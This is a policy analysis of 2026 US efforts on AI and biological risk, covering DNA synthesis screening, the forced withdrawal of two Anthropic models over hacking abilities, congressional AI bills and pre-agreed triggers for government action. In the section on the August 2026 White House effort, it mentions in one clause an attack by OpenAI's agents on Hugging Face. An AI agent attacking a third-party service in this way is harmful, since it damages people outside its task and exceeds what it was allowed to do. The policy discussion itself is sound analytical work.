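NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy in broadly favourable terms. Suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards and run red-team exercises against suppliers and their software. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so universities have a strong reason to check what their laboratories buy.

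The policy binds only people and institutions that take federal money. Others, including companies, private laboratories and individuals, can still buy from suppliers outside the system. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but they don't have to, and those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. NTI also notes that a later president could revise the policy and that NIST's work depends on its funding.

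Other specialists reacted similarly. *Science* reported "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds work on DNA security, called the policy a big step. But Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) also write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents and new laboratory techniques mean many current screening methods need strengthening. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and are prepared to move their funding elsewhere if screening stops working well.

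Foreign suppliers are another weakness. About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis companies are in China, according to ChinaTalk, which recommends that the US bring up screening in its AI talks with China. Melissa Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about the US acting alone, arguing that foreign companies may adopt US standards to keep their American customers. This incentive should work for companies that sell a lot to American universities, but not for those that sell mainly in their own countries.

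Assessments seem to have affected the content of this policy more than its timing. Regular red-teaming by NIST is a natural response to Microsoft's study, and the penalties carry out the Action Plan's call for enforcement. But officials had most of this evidence by late 2025. The delay more likely came from the small, changing White House staff than from doubt about the risk.

### The model withdrawals of June 2026

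The administration moved much faster when the concern was hacking. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary system in which companies would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. He stated in the order that this was not a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both were available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

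Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the administration's system as licensing in practice. Outsiders can't easily judge how the system treats biology because, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the system in early November.

The assessment clearly made a difference here, because Commerce would have had no apparent reason to act without evidence about the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic disputed the grounds for acting, so the episode is better evidence of the assessment's influence than of good judgement.

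It also shows that officials can take a closed model off the market under existing law. They might do the same over biological risks, but several things would be harder.

Evidence on biological risks would take longer to collect than evidence on cyber risks. Testers can let a model attack a practice network and see within days whether it succeeds. Thirty days of early access is enough for written biology tests, since SecureBio needed only a week with GPT-5.5. But Active Site's laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, not counting the time needed to analyse the results. Officials would therefore have to rely on test scores and expert opinion unless companies gave them access much earlier.

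Officials would also find it harder to decide when the model could return. A short withdrawal is useful for software flaws because a company can often repair one within days of hearing about it, but a country cannot produce and distribute a new vaccine in 19 days. Officials would have to base the model's return on better safeguards, such as stronger filters or access for vetted users only, and would need a way to test them.

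A withdrawal also wouldn't work on an open-weight model once people had copied its files. Commerce can't act before a Chinese company releases a model if the company doesn't take part in the American system.

Without an agreed standard, officials could err by withdrawing a useful model because of a dramatic but weak demonstration, like Casagrande's box of test tubes, or by waiting for proof that nobody can safely produce.

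### The White House effort of August 2026

In August 2026 Politico reported that the White House was starting a new biosecurity initiative. The Washington Post reported that it involved the White House cybersecurity office and a senior HHS official. OpenAI had recently briefed officials on biological risk, and *Science* published the study of AI-designed viruses that month.

OpenAI's briefings came at the right time to have influenced policy, and the company took its findings to officials itself. But it had given similar warnings a year earlier without a comparable result. The difference was that the administration's view of AI had changed. The Post's reporters date the shift to the spring of 2026, when new models proved able to break into computer networks. ChinaTalk likewise thinks the June withdrawals and an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, made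 officials take biological risks more seriously.

If so, officials acted on biology partly because of evidence about hacking. This isn't unreasonable, since the companies had also predicted the hacking, and that correct prediction was a reason to pay more attention to their others. But a model's skill at hacking is very weak evidence of how much it helps in a laboratory.

The initiative did not satisfy everyone, and in September the Atlantic Council published a call for Trump to restore the White House's biodefence capacity and update the national strategies. The screening policy is the main concrete result since then, though officials had been working on it long before August.

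### The bills before Congress

Congress could make some of these arrangements permanent, and it has many proposals to choose from. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), covers those on biosecurity and AI in an appendix of about 15 pages.

Three proposals to regulate the most powerful AI models were before Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. These powers are general, so the last column shows how officials could apply them to biological risks.

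| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Possible use on biology |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Officials could evaluate a model, but companies would have no fixed federal standard to meet |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before an advanced model's release | Officials could withhold approval until they had seen biological test results |
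| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Evaluators could ask to test a model during development, before the company adds safeguards |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to give evaluators enough time, because they could start a laboratory trial months before a model's release. But most of its measures would not begin for 18 months. Under any of the three, officials would still have to choose the attacker, the baseline and the model's condition for each test. A law that requires only "biological testing" could let companies choose an easy test.

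Smaller bills deal with biology more directly. The Congressional Research Service lists the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, which would require a study of safeguards against using AI to develop biological and other weapons. The Engineering Biology Readiness Act would require the government's next biodefence threat assessment to cover the risks of engineering biology. Both bills would produce more assessments, but these would be useful only if someone were required to respond to them.

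The screening bills are closer to a finished policy. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have proposed the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would require DNA suppliers to screen every order and customer. The House also has a bipartisan bill. NTI wants Congress to combine the two, order the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year, and have NIST test the screening software against AI-designed sequences. All of these bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

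### Triggers agreed in advance or voluntary arrangements

Raj Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, argues that officials should agree beforehand on what evidence would make them act. He describes a night in 2023 when bird flu had infected a father in a Cambodian village and killed his daughter. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden at once. Panjabi advised waiting, because his team had already agreed that sustained person-to-person spread would count as an emergency, and local hospital data showed no unusual rise in cases.

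The administration has preferred to let companies decide how to manage AI risks. On October 6, 2026, Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, a voluntary agreement that calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. Panjabi objects that companies still choose most of their own safeguards and decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

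He proposes three triggers for AI and biology. The first is evidence that someone without advanced training has used AI to solve experimental problems that previously required an expert's judgement. The second is an order for a dangerous AI-generated sequence, or an attempt to run one through an automated laboratory. The third is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires.

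There are good reasons to set a trigger for action in advance. Officials who choose the threshold before an assessment can't adjust it afterwards. A trigger can also prevent overreaction, as it did in 2023. And it would make an assessment's influence on policy much easier to trace, because meeting the trigger would lead to a known action.

But Panjabi's AI triggers are vaguer than the one he used for bird flu. Novices with AI have already outscored experts on a written virology test, and officials could argue for months about whether that meets his first trigger, because the word "substantially" has no number attached. Nobody has agreed where the thresholds are, so Bill Gates could say in September that AI had crossed one for biological attacks this year, while Guerra had said in August that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous ones.

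The actions he pairs with the triggers also need more work. For the first trigger, he wants independent red-teaming of models before release, and for the second, tools to mark and trace AI-generated designs. These measures would mainly show that a trigger has occurred, and officials would still have to decide what to do next.

Supporters of voluntary arrangements can reasonably argue that the science is too immature for fixed rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have set very different thresholds for similar design tasks, and a threshold that looked demanding in 2025 may be useless by 2027. Companies can revise their own thresholds quickly. They may also share more with officials who can't use the information against them.

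The history of DNA screening is a strong argument against relying on voluntary safeguards. Responsible suppliers screened voluntarily for years and lost business to those that didn't, and Trump's own Action Plan then called for enforcement. AI companies are similarly tempted to loosen their restrictions whenever a competitor releases a less restricted model. The June withdrawals also showed that a voluntary system may last only until officials become alarmed, and that they can then compel a company to act even if it never agreed to any standard.

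Officials could combine the two approaches by asking companies to accept specific triggers voluntarily. Suppose a repeat of Active Site's trial found that the newest models raised beginners' success at a harmless laboratory task from 50% to 70%. Companies could agree now to limit detailed laboratory help to vetted users within 30 days of such a result. An outside body would run the trial, and officials and companies would review the figures every year. These numbers are illustrative, and specialists might choose better ones.

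A company could still break its promise. Commerce might then use export controls as it did in June, and the company might challenge them in court. But the dispute would be about whether the result met a standard the company had already accepted, which is much narrower than the dispute over Mythos 5 and Fable 5.
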